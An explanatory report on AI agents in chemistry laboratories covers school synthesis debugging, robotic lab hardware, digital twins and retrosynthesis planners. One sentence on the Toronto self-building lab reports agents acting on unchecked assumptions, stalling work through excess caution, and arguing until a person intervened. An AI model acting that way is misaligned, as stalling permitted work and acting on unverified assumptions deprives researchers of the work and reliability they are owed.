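# AI agents in the chemistry laboratory: debugging syntheses, verifying compounds and forecasting progress

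## What lies between drawing a molecule and having it in a vial?

Organic synthesis uses chemical reactions to build carbon-based molecules from simpler ones. A chemist who wants a new compound, such as a candidate medicine, first plans a synthetic route, a sequence of reactions that turns purchasable chemicals into the target. In the laboratory, the chemist then runs each reaction, separates the product from everything else in the flask, finds out what went wrong when there is no product, and shows that the substance in the vial has the structure that was drawn.

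Machines have done parts of this work for decades. Tobias and Wahab (2025) recount in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* that DENDRAL, a Stanford University program of the 1960s, proposed chemical structures from instrument data. According to Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, language could coordinate a wider range of tasks after 2023, and a single AI model can now search the literature, write code, call planning software and send instructions to instruments. How far such systems can make a compound with no chemist present depends on the steps involved, and even a very modest synthesis involves most of them.

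### Four steps in a school laboratory

*Four Step Total Synthesis of an H3 Receptor Antagonist* (Smith, Mansfield and colleagues, 2019) describes how five groups of students aged 16 to 18 at a school in Leicestershire, England, made one molecule by working for an hour a week over nine years. The compound is a potential blocker of the histamine H3 receptor, a protein that regulates the release of histamine and other signalling molecules in the nervous system. Drug researchers look for such blockers as treatments for disorders of sleep and attention. Drawn on paper, the molecule resembles many drug candidates, with two linked benzene rings in the middle and a nitrogen-containing ring at each end.

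The synthesis was planned by retrosynthesis, which works backwards from the target. A chemist picks a bond that a known reaction could form, cuts it on paper, and repeats this with the pieces until suppliers sell all of them. The natural first cut here was between the two benzene rings, because the Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins such rings, works in open air and tolerates many other groups in the molecule. Another cut went through the amide, a link between a nitrogen atom and a carbon atom that is also bonded to an oxygen. Two more detached the side chain and the ring at its end, so the plan had four reactions.

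Such a diagram leaves out much of what the planners considered. They wanted the intermediates, the compounds made along the way, to crystallise, since crystals are easy to purify with school equipment. They also wanted them to survive a week in a cupboard. They turned down one published procedure because its solvent was too hazardous for a school, and found a precedent that used a different solvent.

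Buying materials is partly a chemical decision. The supplier Enamine alone has 143,000 building blocks in stock for a planner to choose from, according to *Elsevier adds 43 million Enamine make-on-demand compounds to Reaxys*. The contents of a bottle can vary. The *Instructions for Authors* of Organic Syntheses, a journal whose editors repeat every procedure before publication, require the source of each chemical, particularly where trace impurities may differ between suppliers. The students' last ingredient came as a mixture of two isomers (molecules with the same formula and different structures) in a ratio of 1 to 0.3.

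Running a reaction means deciding what to add to the flask, in what order, how fast, at what temperature, and when to stop. The amide step took ten minutes of stirring, while the Suzuki step needed heating overnight. The students used thin-layer chromatography to judge whether a reaction had finished. In this technique, a solvent carries a spot of the mixture up a coated plate, and different compounds travel different distances. The spot of the starting material fades as the reaction consumes it.

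The next step is workup, which means stopping the reaction and separating the product from the mixture, often by shaking it with water or filtering it. This is where the school synthesis went wrong. The students first used a palladium catalyst in insoluble capsules, which could be removed with a simple filter. The plate suggested that the Suzuki reaction had run to completion, but the students struggled to isolate any product. The group eventually worked out that the product was also insoluble, so they had been catching it on the filter with the catalyst and throwing both away. After switching to a more traditional catalyst, they could collect the product by filtration.

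Purification removes the impurities that remain in a crude product. The students used recrystallisation. They dissolved the solid in hot solvent, let the solution cool, and collected the crystals while most of the impurities stayed dissolved. Chemists often distil liquids. Column chromatography separates compounds as they wash through a packed tube. It is very effective, but Utah Tech University's *Running a Reaction* warns students that it is slow and uses a lot of solvent. The University of Rochester's *Not Voodoo X.4*, a guide to laboratory practice, puts a stage called "Diagnosis" between workup and purification, in which the chemist analyses the crude mixture.

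The third reaction worked at first but gave little product. The group suspected poor solubility again and changed the solvent. After the fourth reaction, the students had a small amount of white solid, which they recrystallised. They still needed to characterise it, which means collecting evidence about what it was. The school had none of the instruments for this, so the samples went to the University of Oxford. The final vial held two isomers in a ratio of 1 to 0.3, the same ratio as in the purchased ingredient.

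### Yield, purity and identity

A chemist with a finished product has three things to establish, and success with one guarantees nothing about the others.

Yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. *Facile Amide Bond Formation with TCFH−NMI in an Organic Laboratory Course* (Baldwin, Conrad-Marut and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 16 university students who followed the same instructions for a simple amide coupling. For one of the two amides they could make, the starting materials could give at most about 230 milligrams, so the average yield of 57% meant roughly 130 milligrams. Across both amides, yields ranged from 7% to 82%. The student with the 7% yield had spilled some material and had not cooled the mixture before filtering it, but still had enough product to measure and obtained the same kinds of data on it as everyone else.

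Purity is the share of the sample that consists of the product. Suppose the theoretical maximum is 100 milligrams and the vial holds 90, a fifth of which is leftover solvent. The yield appears to be 90% but is actually 72%. The journal Organic Syntheses requires evidence of at least 97% purity for the same material used to calculate the yield, so that chemists can't report the weight of an impure batch alongside the purity of a purified portion.

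Confirming a compound's identity means showing that its molecules have the intended structure. A white solid obtained in 90% yield and 99% purity can still be the wrong isomer. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Experimental details and characterisation required for journal articles* calls for evidence of both purity and identity, and states that an accurate mass is not evidence of purity. A compound from an unusual reaction needs stronger evidence than one from a standard reaction of a well-established starting material.

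Three measurements supply most of this evidence.

**NMR**, nuclear magnetic resonance, measures the radio frequencies at which atomic nuclei, usually hydrogen or carbon, respond in a strong magnetic field. Nearby atoms shift each frequency slightly, so hydrogen atoms in different surroundings give separate peaks, and the area of a peak reflects how many atoms produce it. In the school's final product, the hydrogens of certain methyl groups gave a peak at 0.86 on the usual scale for one isomer and at 0.95 for the other, and the areas of the two peaks gave the proportion of each isomer in the mixture.

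**LC-MS** (liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry) pushes a dissolved mixture through a packed column, which slows some compounds more than others, then weighs the emerging compounds as ions (electrically charged molecules). A chemist can use it during a reaction to see whether anything with the expected mass has formed and what else is in the flask.

**HRMS**, high-resolution mass spectrometry, measures the mass of an ion to about a thousandth of a mass unit. This can distinguish formulas that an ordinary spectrometer cannot. For example, an oxygen atom and a carbon atom with four hydrogens both weigh 16 to the nearest unit, but their masses differ by 0.036. The Royal Society of Chemistry allows an error of up to 5 parts per million for common ways of making the ions, which is 0.0013 mass units for one of the amides in the student experiment, whose ion has a mass of 259.

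Isomers have the same formula and therefore the same mass, so even a perfect HRMS result can't show which one is in the vial. NMR can often distinguish them, but a spectrum that matches expectations doesn't prove the structure.

### Why long routes are fragile

If each of *n* steps has a yield *y*, the fraction of material left at the end is *yⁿ*. Ten steps at 90%, which most chemists would consider a good yield, leave 35%. The school students averaged 72% on their amide step, and ten steps at that yield would leave less than 4%. Their Suzuki step averaged 45%, with runs as low as 16%, so on average about a third of the material remained after the first two reactions.

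A chemist can make up for lost material by starting with more, but that doesn't help when a step fails outright. If each step has a probability of 0.8 of working the first time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight steps of a synthesis work the first time is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

The 0.8 is illustrative, but not pessimistic. Enamine's *REAL Compounds* gives success rates of over 85% for standard syntheses of one or two steps and over 65% for advanced ones of one to three. These are a supplier's figures for compounds it lists because its own well-tested reactions should produce them. Unfamiliar chemistry will usually have lower success rates. A published procedure doesn't guarantee success either. The editors of Organic Syntheses often struggle to reproduce the yields that authors report, even though the journal demands far more detail than most.

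The 17% doesn't account for retrying failed steps. With the same odds, a chemist who started over after every failure would need about 25 reactions, on average, to complete the eight steps, while one who had kept enough of each intermediate to repeat only the failed step would need 10. That reduction assumes the failures were due to chance, whereas repeating the school's first filtration would have thrown the product away every time.

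### Three kinds of automation

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, databases and instruments. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment from a set range and machines carry it out. Either can exist without the other. An agent can plan syntheses without carrying them out, and Tobias and Wahab date the first published self-driving system for optimising chemical reactions to 1988, long before language models could run one.

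The qualification about a set range is important. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) compares a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both succeed in their own surroundings, but only the self-driving car has to cope with much that its designers did not foresee. The paper also proposes asking separately how a system selects experiments, how it performs them, and how it interprets the results, which is a useful way to divide up automation.

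Automated handling means that machines measure, mix, heat, filter and move samples. A sample changer that feeds tubes into an NMR instrument overnight automates only handling. Automated decision-making means that software chooses what to do next, such as which solvent to try or which route to abandon. Automated interpretation, which DENDRAL did without a robot, means that software turns raw measurements into a conclusion, for instance that the flask contains the intended amide in 45% yield.

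Real systems mix these unevenly. Tobias and Wahab list a 2022 study among their notable self-driving laboratories. In it, a machine-learning model found substantially better conditions for Suzuki couplings, but people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products. One of the classification schemes they describe scores hardware and software separately, which improves on a single scale, but it groups decisions and interpretation together under software. Separating them is useful for synthesis, because a program can be good at choosing the next experiment and poor at working out what the last one made.

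Machines could plausibly do most of the jobs in the school synthesis. Planning software proposes routes, and robot platforms can stir, heat and filter. Unattended synthesis also depends on two jobs that are harder to automate. One is debugging, which means finding out why a step failed and changing it so that it works. Without debugging, the eight-step route above reaches the end about one time in six. Two of the school's four steps needed a change of procedure, and a more precise robot would not have helped with either.

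Standard definitions of laboratory autonomy treat recovering from failures as an exception. On the main scale in Tobias and Wahab, a laboratory already qualifies as self-driving if people step in only for anomalies, while Kumar and colleagues reserve recovery from failures for the highest of their five levels of autonomy. In chemistry, handling anomalies is a large part of the work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds higher autonomy only in narrow areas of the field, partly because failed experiments are hard to make use of. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best current systems "fenced-in explorers", fast and reliable inside a well-defined space. He lists adapting to failures among the abilities that would let them work beyond it.

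The other job is checking that the product is the intended compound. Debugging can start only after a person or program notices that a step failed, and in the school laboratory the plate indicated success while the product was in the bin. A machine relying on the plate alone would have carried a nearly empty flask to the next reaction. A wrong product is worse than a missing one because it can go unnoticed for longer. An isomer with the right mass may react normally in every later step, leaving the final vial mislabelled.

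## What can automated chemistry laboratories do today, and what still needs human hands?

The main difference between automated laboratories is whether they pump liquids through a single compact device or use a robot to carry containers between separate instruments. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, find that compact devices are easier to control but hard to extend. Systems with separate instruments are easier to expand, but they need more elaborate robots, software and error handling to stay reliable. The hardware also determines which steps of a synthesis a person still has to do.

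### The main kinds of hardware

Chemists who want to run many reactions at once usually use a pipetting robot and plates, which are blocks with rows of small wells, often 96. The robot fills each well with a different combination of solutions, and other devices seal, heat, shake and analyse the plate. This method, called high-throughput experimentation, suits questions such as which of 24 catalysts works best in a particular Suzuki coupling, because every well goes through the same steps. Plate systems rarely isolate products, because a typical well holds a millilitre or less, which is enough to analyse but seldom enough to purify and carry into the next reaction. A person therefore usually repeats the best conditions in a flask.

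A flow reactor replaces the flask with tubing. Pumps bring the solutions together, and the mixture reacts as it travels through a heated or illuminated section. The reaction time is the volume of that section divided by the flow rate, so a 3.9-millilitre reactor fed at 0.39 millilitres a minute gives a reaction time of ten minutes. Heat and light penetrate a thin tube evenly, and an instrument at the outlet can analyse the product as it emerges. Flow reactors handle solids badly, and a different kind of reaction may need different parts.

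In 2019 Connor Coley and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly solved the second problem with a robotic arm that rearranged the reactor's modules between syntheses. Software proposed the routes, chemists filled in the practical details, and the platform made 15 drugs and drug-like molecules. Coley now writes that the platform worked "only within narrow boundaries" and that AI-generated recipes still lack much of the detail a laboratory needs.

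Batch synthesisers still run reactions in flasks. The best known, the Chemputer from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, uses pumps and valves to connect ordinary kinds of glassware. A chemist writes the procedure in XDL, a chemical programming language, as a series of steps such as adding a solvent, stirring for an hour and filtering. A separate file describes a particular machine's flasks, pumps and valves and how they connect. Software combines the two into commands for that machine, so the same procedure can run on any other machine with suitable parts.

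The Chemputer covers more of a synthesis than most machines, since it can also filter, separate layers of liquid and evaporate solvent. People still load the chemicals and supply whatever the published procedure leaves out. AI agents are starting to help write the instructions for automated labs. SuanNi's *Can AI Agents Translate Chemistry Papers into Fully Automated Lab Experiments?* describes a system that extracts procedures from the literature, converts them into a chemical programming language, checks the result in simulation and runs it on robots, with both successes and failures.

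Mobile robots can carry samples between instruments. In 2020 Benjamin Burger and others at the University of Liverpool used a one-armed wheeled robot to move vials between stations in an ordinary laboratory. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, in a search for mixtures that use light to release hydrogen from water. In 2024 Tianwei Dai and others from the same laboratory used mobile robots to take samples from a synthesis machine to LC-MS and NMR instruments that human chemists could still use. Software then used both sets of data to select which reactions to pursue. A mobile robot extends automation to any instrument it can reach and load, but the chemistry is still limited to what the stations can do.

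In a remotely operated laboratory, the user sends instructions over a network to equipment elsewhere and receives data back. In principle, the user can run any operation for which the site has a machine and a tested procedure. Someone at the site still has to unpack chemicals, restock the machines and clear jams. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an OpenAI model designed and revised biology experiments run in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, where technicians work among the machines.

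### Keeping track of the bench

With any of this hardware, software can write a command that is valid code but physically impossible, such as drawing liquid from an empty well or lowering a pipette onto a plate that still has its lid on. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system meant to prevent this. VERID runs a laboratory with a pipetting robot, a small robotic arm and an optical plate reader. As the equipment works, VERID updates a digital twin, a software model of the bench that records the position of every plate and pipette tip, the contents of each well and the height of the liquid in it. When an AI agent proposes a set of commands, VERID tries them on a copy of the model and passes them to the robot only if they succeed there.

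The team tested VERID with food colouring and water, using a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the agent. In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye. The tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead.

That workaround caused a new error. Readings from the eighth tip came out 28% to 47% lower than the others. The agent stopped the work and designed an experiment to find out why. It repeated the mixing with the eighth tip left dry, then with the first tip left dry, and the low reading moved to whichever tip had stayed dry. The eighth tip had been accurate. Mixing had coated the insides of the other seven with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells and increased the dose by about 41%. A person had decided which of the protocol's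 limitations were worth tackling, but the agent found this cause without help. The simulation could not predict the problem because it tracked volumes and shapes, not films of liquid on plastic.

In another test, a person had to find the cause of an error. The agent was supposed to dilute four dyes twofold, eleven times in a row, but three of them were diluted only 1.4- to 1.5-fold at each step. Over eleven steps, an error of that size turns a 2,048-fold dilution into about a 60-fold one. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was close. The operator watched side-view video and saw that the pipette tips were touching the bottoms of the wells, where they picked up a dense layer of dye. Some pressed so tightly against the plastic that nothing came out. The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed how it mixed, which brought the dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.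 When an instrument error interrupted the final measurement, VERID still had a record of the finished plate, so the agent could resume without repeating the pipetting.

In a third test, the agent had to estimate the composition of unknown dye mixtures from camera images without supervision. It did much better in a run where it had notes from an earlier one.

Google has since used VERID on real biology. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the project, describes a screen involving the protein myoglobin in which the system appeared to have found a better molecule. Control experiments showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target, and the system changed its design rules for the next round. Google calls the set-up a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

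Dyed water is easy to work with because it doesn't corrode equipment, react with air or suddenly turn solid. *MATTERIX* (2026) describes a digital twin for chemistry laboratories that also simulates powders, heat transfer and basic reaction rates.

### Adapting a laboratory to a new experiment

A self-driving laboratory can run only the procedures its builders prepared it for, and adding a new one usually takes specialist engineers. In November 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto presented a system in which AI agents do much of this engineering (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, *Self-Building Labs*, 2026). The system starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to its instrument-control software. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra build a digital twin of the room, identify the abilities that the experiment needs but the laboratory lacks, and develop them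 in simulation and then on the real robots.

The real robot could often carry objects straight away, but the agent had to learn to grip and insert them to within a millimetre by trial and error, using cameras and force sensors. Working out each movement afresh was too slow for chemistry, so the system saved successful sequences as ordinary scripts, which run without the AI model unless something unexpected happens.

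The main demonstration on real equipment produced cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. A pipetting robot carried out 236 commands to fill a 96-well plate with different mixtures. A robotic arm then moved the plate through 19 stages, taking it to a sealing machine, a holder where the arm changed its grip, and an optical reader that warmed and measured the plate for eight hours. People provided the initial information and approved the plan. They also made the stock solutions by hand in a fume hood and pipetted them into the plate the robot drew from.

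The agents also learned to operate RoboChem-Flex, a flow platform developed at the University of Amsterdam. They built a model of how liquid moves through its tubing, which in 12 tests with plain solvent predicted the liquid's arrival to within 1.4 seconds after journeys of five to ten minutes. An agent then ran ten light-driven reactions and analysed the products with an NMR instrument connected to the reactor. Experts supervised, and an operator helped to establish how deep a needle should go into a vial, which the cameras couldn't show. Although the conditions varied, the ratio of product signal to reference signal stayed between 0.30 and 0.36 in the seven runs that the team compared. The campaign is therefore only weak evidence that an agent can improve a reaction, though it is good evidence that one can learn to run the platform.

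In one case, a device for stirring and illuminating vials lacked a holder, so the system designed one, 3D-printed it and had a robotic arm press it into place. Two arms then passed a vial between them and set it in the holder, where the device stirred it for a minute.

The most ambitious examples exist only in simulation. They include a flow reactor inside a sealed glovebox, a workflow that takes six vials from powder dispensing to mixing at another workstation, and a robot that rides a lift to deliver an NMR sample. In the real experiments, agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or were so cautious that the work stalled. When agents disagreed, they could keep arguing without reaching a decision until a person intervened.

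### Robots using equipment made for people

Laboratory equipment is generally designed for human hands. In the early days of the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. The Toronto team had similar trouble with a liquid chromatography instrument. The finished routine for loading a plate takes 32 actions, in which the robot has to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer without forcing it, and lower the plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare.

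A robot that can use ordinary tools could work in an ordinary laboratory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentChemist*, tried this with a wheeled robot that has two arms, cameras, and microphones in its grippers. They had it use a rubber-bulb pipette to perform titrations, in which a chemist adds a base to an acid drop by drop and follows the change in pH. The robot squeezed the bulb slowly and estimated the volume of liquid from how far the gripper had closed. It also listened for the drops, because colourless liquid in clear glass is hard to see on camera.

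The longest titration, of maleic acid, ran for 7 hours and 49 minutes without intervention and produced 2,322 data points. From these, the system calculated the acid's two pKa values, which measure its strength, as 1.91 and 6.23. The literature values are 1.92 and 6.23. Further runs gave errors of up to 2.6%.

People had already placed the instruments in preset positions and calibrated the gripper. The arms had learned their basic movements from recordings of people steering them by remote control. Before starting, the robot checked that the beaker was on the stirrer and the pH probe was in the liquid, but it has no general ability to set up the experiment if they are not. If a problem falls outside its built-in corrections, the robot reports it to the user and waits.

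In *Embodied Science Agents*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used another two-armed robot with conventional instruments to treat water containing a red dye. Over 15 rounds without human intervention, their system raised the share of light passing through the treated water from 82% to 99.7%. In both experiments, a single reading was enough to track progress. This is seldom true of organic synthesis, as the school students found when their thin-layer plate gave a misleading result.

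### Six physical obstacles

Robots have difficulty weighing powders, a routine task for chemists. Some powders clump, some cling to the spatula, and some stay put, then pour out all at once. AgentChemist weighed table salt, which flows unusually well, with an average error of 0.096 grams over ten attempts. Two attempts missed the team's own error target of 0.12 grams, but the team counted all ten as successes. An error of a tenth of a gram matters little in a 2.5-gram portion of salt, but it could ruin the proportions of the university students' amide coupling, where the maximum yield was about 230 milligrams. Purpose-built dispensers are much more precise with powders that flow well. The usual workaround is for a person to dissolve the solids first, as the Toronto team did for its quantum dots.

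Viscous liquids are hard for a pipetting robot to dispense accurately because they move slowly, trap air and stick to the tip, so some of what the robot draws up may not come out. Even the dyed water in Google's test left enough behind to distort the next dose by two-fifths. AgentChemist calculates volume from its gripper's movement using a fixed conversion factor measured in advance, which can't adjust to a thicker liquid. A chemist can see liquid hanging in the tip and wait, but a robot needs someone to measure that liquid first and set the speeds and pauses. A new synthesis keeps producing liquids that no one has measured.

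Air-sensitive materials react with oxygen or moisture, so chemists handle them in sealed glassware or in a glovebox, a chamber full of unreactive gas with gloves built into its wall. Flow reactors and batch synthesisers are well suited to these materials because their liquids already travel through closed tubing. Getting materials into them, especially solids, is difficult, and so is fitting a robot into a cramped glovebox. Bai and colleagues used their system to search 10,000 combinations of equipment position and grip angle for a glovebox, but no robot has yet tried the resulting layout.

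Solids can clog the tubing of a flow reactor. Many reactions that start as clear solutions produce crystals or insoluble salts, which collect at bends and valves in narrow tubing until the pressure rises and the flow stops. The school's Suzuki product, which was insoluble enough to stay on a filter, might well have caused such a blockage. Chemists can choose a different solvent, dilute the mixture or use wider tubing, but each change affects the reaction, and someone has to anticipate the problem. A stirred flask tolerates solids far better, which is a major reason to build flask-based machines like the Chemputer.

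Purification requires many small judgements. Two layers of liquid may separate cleanly or form an emulsion that lasts for hours. Crystals may appear on cooling, or only after the chemist scratches the glass. A column needs a solvent mixture suited to the compound, and then someone has to decide which portions of the liquid to keep. Machines can carry out all these operations when the behaviour of the mixture is known. The 2026 demonstrations mostly avoided purification. The quantum dots were measured in their wells, and the flow platform analysed its product in the reaction mixture. VERID's dyes and AgentChemist's titrations had no product to purify.

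Breakdowns matter most at night, when automated laboratories are supposed to have an advantage because they can keep working. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of starting material can halt the work. According to Sisson, an alert then goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the fault.

Software can make some of these calls unnecessary. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a platform that restarts automatically after faults that are probably temporary, such as a lost connection. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the platform stops and waits for a person. It also won't start any chemistry until a technician has finished setting up the equipment. *LabRobFail* (2026) describes an AI model that monitors a robot, diagnoses its mistakes and suggests how to recover, which raised success rates by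 4 to 16 percentage points in work based on simulated laboratories. Automatic restarts only work if the machine reports a fault, and Bai and colleagues found that some of their devices failed without producing any error message, so the agent couldn't tell failure from success.

### Are they still "fenced-in explorers"?

Coley's explorers are fast and reliable within their limits, but they can investigate only the ideas that their equipment can test. Most of the examples fit this description. The wastewater robot searched among more than 200 million possible conditions, but every one was a variation on the same treatment. AgentChemist can handle new layouts and some new tasks, within limits that its designers set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a similar trade-off across the field, in which a laboratory may be well integrated but limited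 to a narrow range of physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent.

"Reliable" may be too generous a word. VERID's first dilution series was badly wrong even though the robot had carried out its commands as written, and a person had to use a video to find out why.

The self-building laboratory is the best counterexample, because it can extend what it is able to do. It learned to open a drawer that engineers had designed for human hands, and it made a part that its equipment lacked. An engineer would once have had to make these extensions, but they are small, and people still supervised the work, prepared solutions and supplied facts that the sensors couldn't detect. The school's four-step synthesis would still be a severe test, because the system would have to weigh solids, detect that a product had ended up on the wrong side of a filter, and recrystallise what it recovered.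 It has not yet done any of these on real equipment.

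## How do AI systems plan a synthetic route, and how good are the plans?

Route planning needs no laboratory equipment, and chemists have been writing software for it since the 1960s. Early programs followed rules that chemists wrote by hand. Most later ones learn from databases of published reactions, and general-purpose language models can now propose routes as well. They all automate retrosynthesis, which the planners of the school synthesis did on paper.

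### How a planner searches

A typical planner has a one-step model and a search algorithm. The one-step model takes a molecule and suggests and scores precursors, the compounds that could react to form it. The search algorithm decides which precursor to break down next and stops when everything left is on a list of purchasable chemicals. Input and output molecules are usually written in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text, such as CC(=O)O for acetic acid.

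Suppose the target is an amide made from benzylamine and an acid with two linked benzene rings, one of which carries a methoxy group. The stock list holds four chemicals: benzylamine, 4-methoxyphenylboronic acid, 4-bromobenzoic acid and the methyl ester of 4-bromobenzoic acid. A best-first search always works on the unfinished route with the highest combined score. With invented scores, it might go like this:

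1. For the target, the model suggests cutting the amide (0.6) or cutting the bond between the rings (0.25). The search tries the amide first. Benzylamine is in stock but the two-ring acid is not, so the search has to find a way to make it.
2. For the acid, the model suggests a Suzuki coupling of 4-bromobenzoic acid with the boronic acid (0.3). Both are in stock, which completes a two-step route with a score of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The model also suggests making the acid from its methyl ester (0.5). That unfinished route scores 0.30, the highest so far.
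3. For the two-ring ester, the model suggests a Suzuki coupling of the smaller ester with the boronic acid (0.9). Both are in stock, so this completes a three-step route with a score of 0.27.

The search can now stop, because the route that cuts between the rings first scores only 0.25 so far, and the steps still needed to trace its pieces back to the stock list can only lower that score. In the laboratory, the chemist would run the winning route in reverse, coupling the rings, converting the ester to the acid and then forming the amide.

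A chemist might well prefer the two-step route because it makes the same compound with one fewer reaction. Many programs allow for this by converting each score to a penalty, its negative logarithm, and adding a fixed amount per step. The route with the lowest total ranks first. Without the fixed amount, the three-step route totals 1.31 and the two-step route 1.71. Adding 0.5 per step raises the totals to 2.81 and 2.71, which puts the two-step route first, so the ranking depends partly on the amount chosen.

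Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, spends some of its effort on options that look less promising. It repeatedly picks a branch, extends it, estimates how close the result is to purchasable chemicals, and passes that estimate back up the branch. A common rule for picking the next branch is to take the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the branch's average result so far, *P* is the one-step model's score, *N* is the number of visits to the molecule above, *n* is the number of visits to this branch, and *c* sets how adventurous the search is. Take *c* as 1, and suppose every visit so far has gone to the amide cut, with an average result of 0.5. After four visits the amide cut has a value of 0.74 and the untried cut between the rings has 0.50. After eight visits the values are 0.69 and 0.71, so the search finally tries the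 other cut.

A compromise like this is necessary because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 50 suggestions for each molecule, there are 125,000 sequences of three steps and about 10¹⁷ of ten. No program can examine them all, so it has to drop most branches early, including some that would have led to good routes.

Chematica, a planner built on hand-written reaction rules, had a serious weakness. According to *Computational Planning of the Synthesis of Complex Natural Products* (2020), it rarely followed a series of steps that each simplified the molecule only slightly but set up an efficient cut later. The program improved markedly after its developers added a fairly small number of rules for planning several steps ahead, such as which reactions a particular choice makes possible or rules out. The team then made three natural products in the laboratory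 using routes the program had designed.

### Finding a route is easy to score

Developers often report the share of targets for which a planner finds some route to purchasable chemicals. A computer can check a stock list quickly, but this measure doesn't test whether the reactions in the route would work. For example, a planner would score 100% if it claimed to make every molecule in one step from benzylamine, a purchasable chemical.

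In *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, Morgunov and Batista (2025) criticise the field for relying on measures that reward completing a route over getting the chemistry right. They also built a common format for the output of different planners, so researchers can compare them on the same targets with proper estimates of statistical uncertainty.

The search makes the problem worse because it accepts any sequence that reaches the stock list, and an impossible reaction can shorten the route. If 95% of a one-step model's suggestions were chemically sound, a ten-step route made of typical suggestions would have about a 60% chance of containing no unsound step. Routes returned by the search could easily do worse, because a false step that skips three difficult ones makes a route more likely to reach the stock list.

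The score also depends on the stock list. Besides the building blocks that Enamine keeps in stock, the chemistry database Reaxys lists 43 million compounds that the company would make to order. A planner that treats these as purchasable will finish many more routes, because it leaves the last reactions to Enamine, whose attempts sometimes fail.

A long list of finished routes can therefore contain little evidence that they work. SynthAtlas, for example, offers AI-generated routes to more than 1,000 natural products. Chiralpedia, a chemistry website, recommends it as a source of ideas but warns that nobody has tested the routes experimentally.

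### RetroChimera and the quality of single steps

A search can use only the reactions that its one-step model predicts, so better predictions should lead to better routes. RetroChimera, a one-step model from Microsoft published in *Nature* in 2026, combines two models, NeuralLoc and R-SMILES 2. According to Mahale (2026) in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, NeuralLoc edits the molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. R-SMILES 2 is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and writes the precursors as text.

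The two approaches tend to make different mistakes. An editing model starts with the target's atoms and changes particular bonds, which limits how wrong its proposals can be but also restricts it to the kinds of edits it has learned. A model that writes text can propose almost anything, including precursors that could never give the target.

RetroChimera merges the two ranked lists by giving each suggestion points based on which model made it and how high that model ranked it, using point values learned from data. For example, if first place on one list gave five points and third place on either list gave three, a suggestion ranked third on both would total six points and outrank one that came first on a single list. Mahale reports that the combination seems to find more of the rarer reactions and still perform well on common ones.

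The standard test of a one-step model hides the starting materials of a recorded reaction and counts how often they appear among the model's top suggestions. The test is harder with drug companies' internal records, because their chemistry differs from what the companies publish and the model has not trained on it. An early version of the paper *Chimera* (2024) tests the model on 10,444 reactions from Novartis and reports that it performed well despite this difference. The published version adds data from GSK.

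This test can mark a good answer wrong, since most molecules can be made in several ways and the record holds only one. The team therefore also asked chemists to judge suggestions without knowing their source. According to Mahale, the chemists found fewer hallucinated reactions among RetroChimera's suggestions and tended to prefer its suggestion when it differed from the recorded reaction.

Microsoft says chemists preferred the model's "routes" to the real reactions in its training data. Mahale describes a narrower comparison, of single reactions, in which the preference applies only where the model's suggestion differed from the recorded reaction. Somebody also ran the recorded reaction and got the product, an advantage that isn't counted when chemists judge the two on paper. Still, the result is a good reason to think that the standard test underrates the model.

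Microsoft also warns that the model's lower-ranked suggestions are more likely to be hallucinations. This matters because a route search uses those suggestions when the top-ranked ones fail to produce a route.

Calculations based on physics can check a proposed reaction without relying on reaction records. *Modeling Reaction Feasibility to Identify New Opportunities for Sigmatropic Rearrangements* (Jensen, 2026) discusses a study by Jordan Liles, Connor Coley and others of reactions in which a molecule reorganises its own bonds. They looked for natural products with no reported synthesis that might form this way from a precursor at most three steps from purchasable chemicals. They then calculated the energy barrier for each rearrangement and discarded those above 40 kilocalories per mole. From 23 promising candidates, they chose norbrachycoumarin, which chemists had isolated in 1986 but never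 synthesised, and confirmed in the laboratory that the predicted rearrangement worked.

Jensen welcomes the study partly because so few computational predictions are tested in the laboratory. The calculations suit reactions with a simple, well-understood mechanism. Solvents, catalysts and metals make the calculations harder, so they would help much less with a palladium-catalysed Suzuki coupling.

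### Twelve routes to unpublished targets

A general-purpose language model can plan a route without a separate search program, and it can take instructions that are hard to express as a score. *Synthelite* (2025), from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a planner in which a language model proposes the reactions and a chemist can redirect it in ordinary language.

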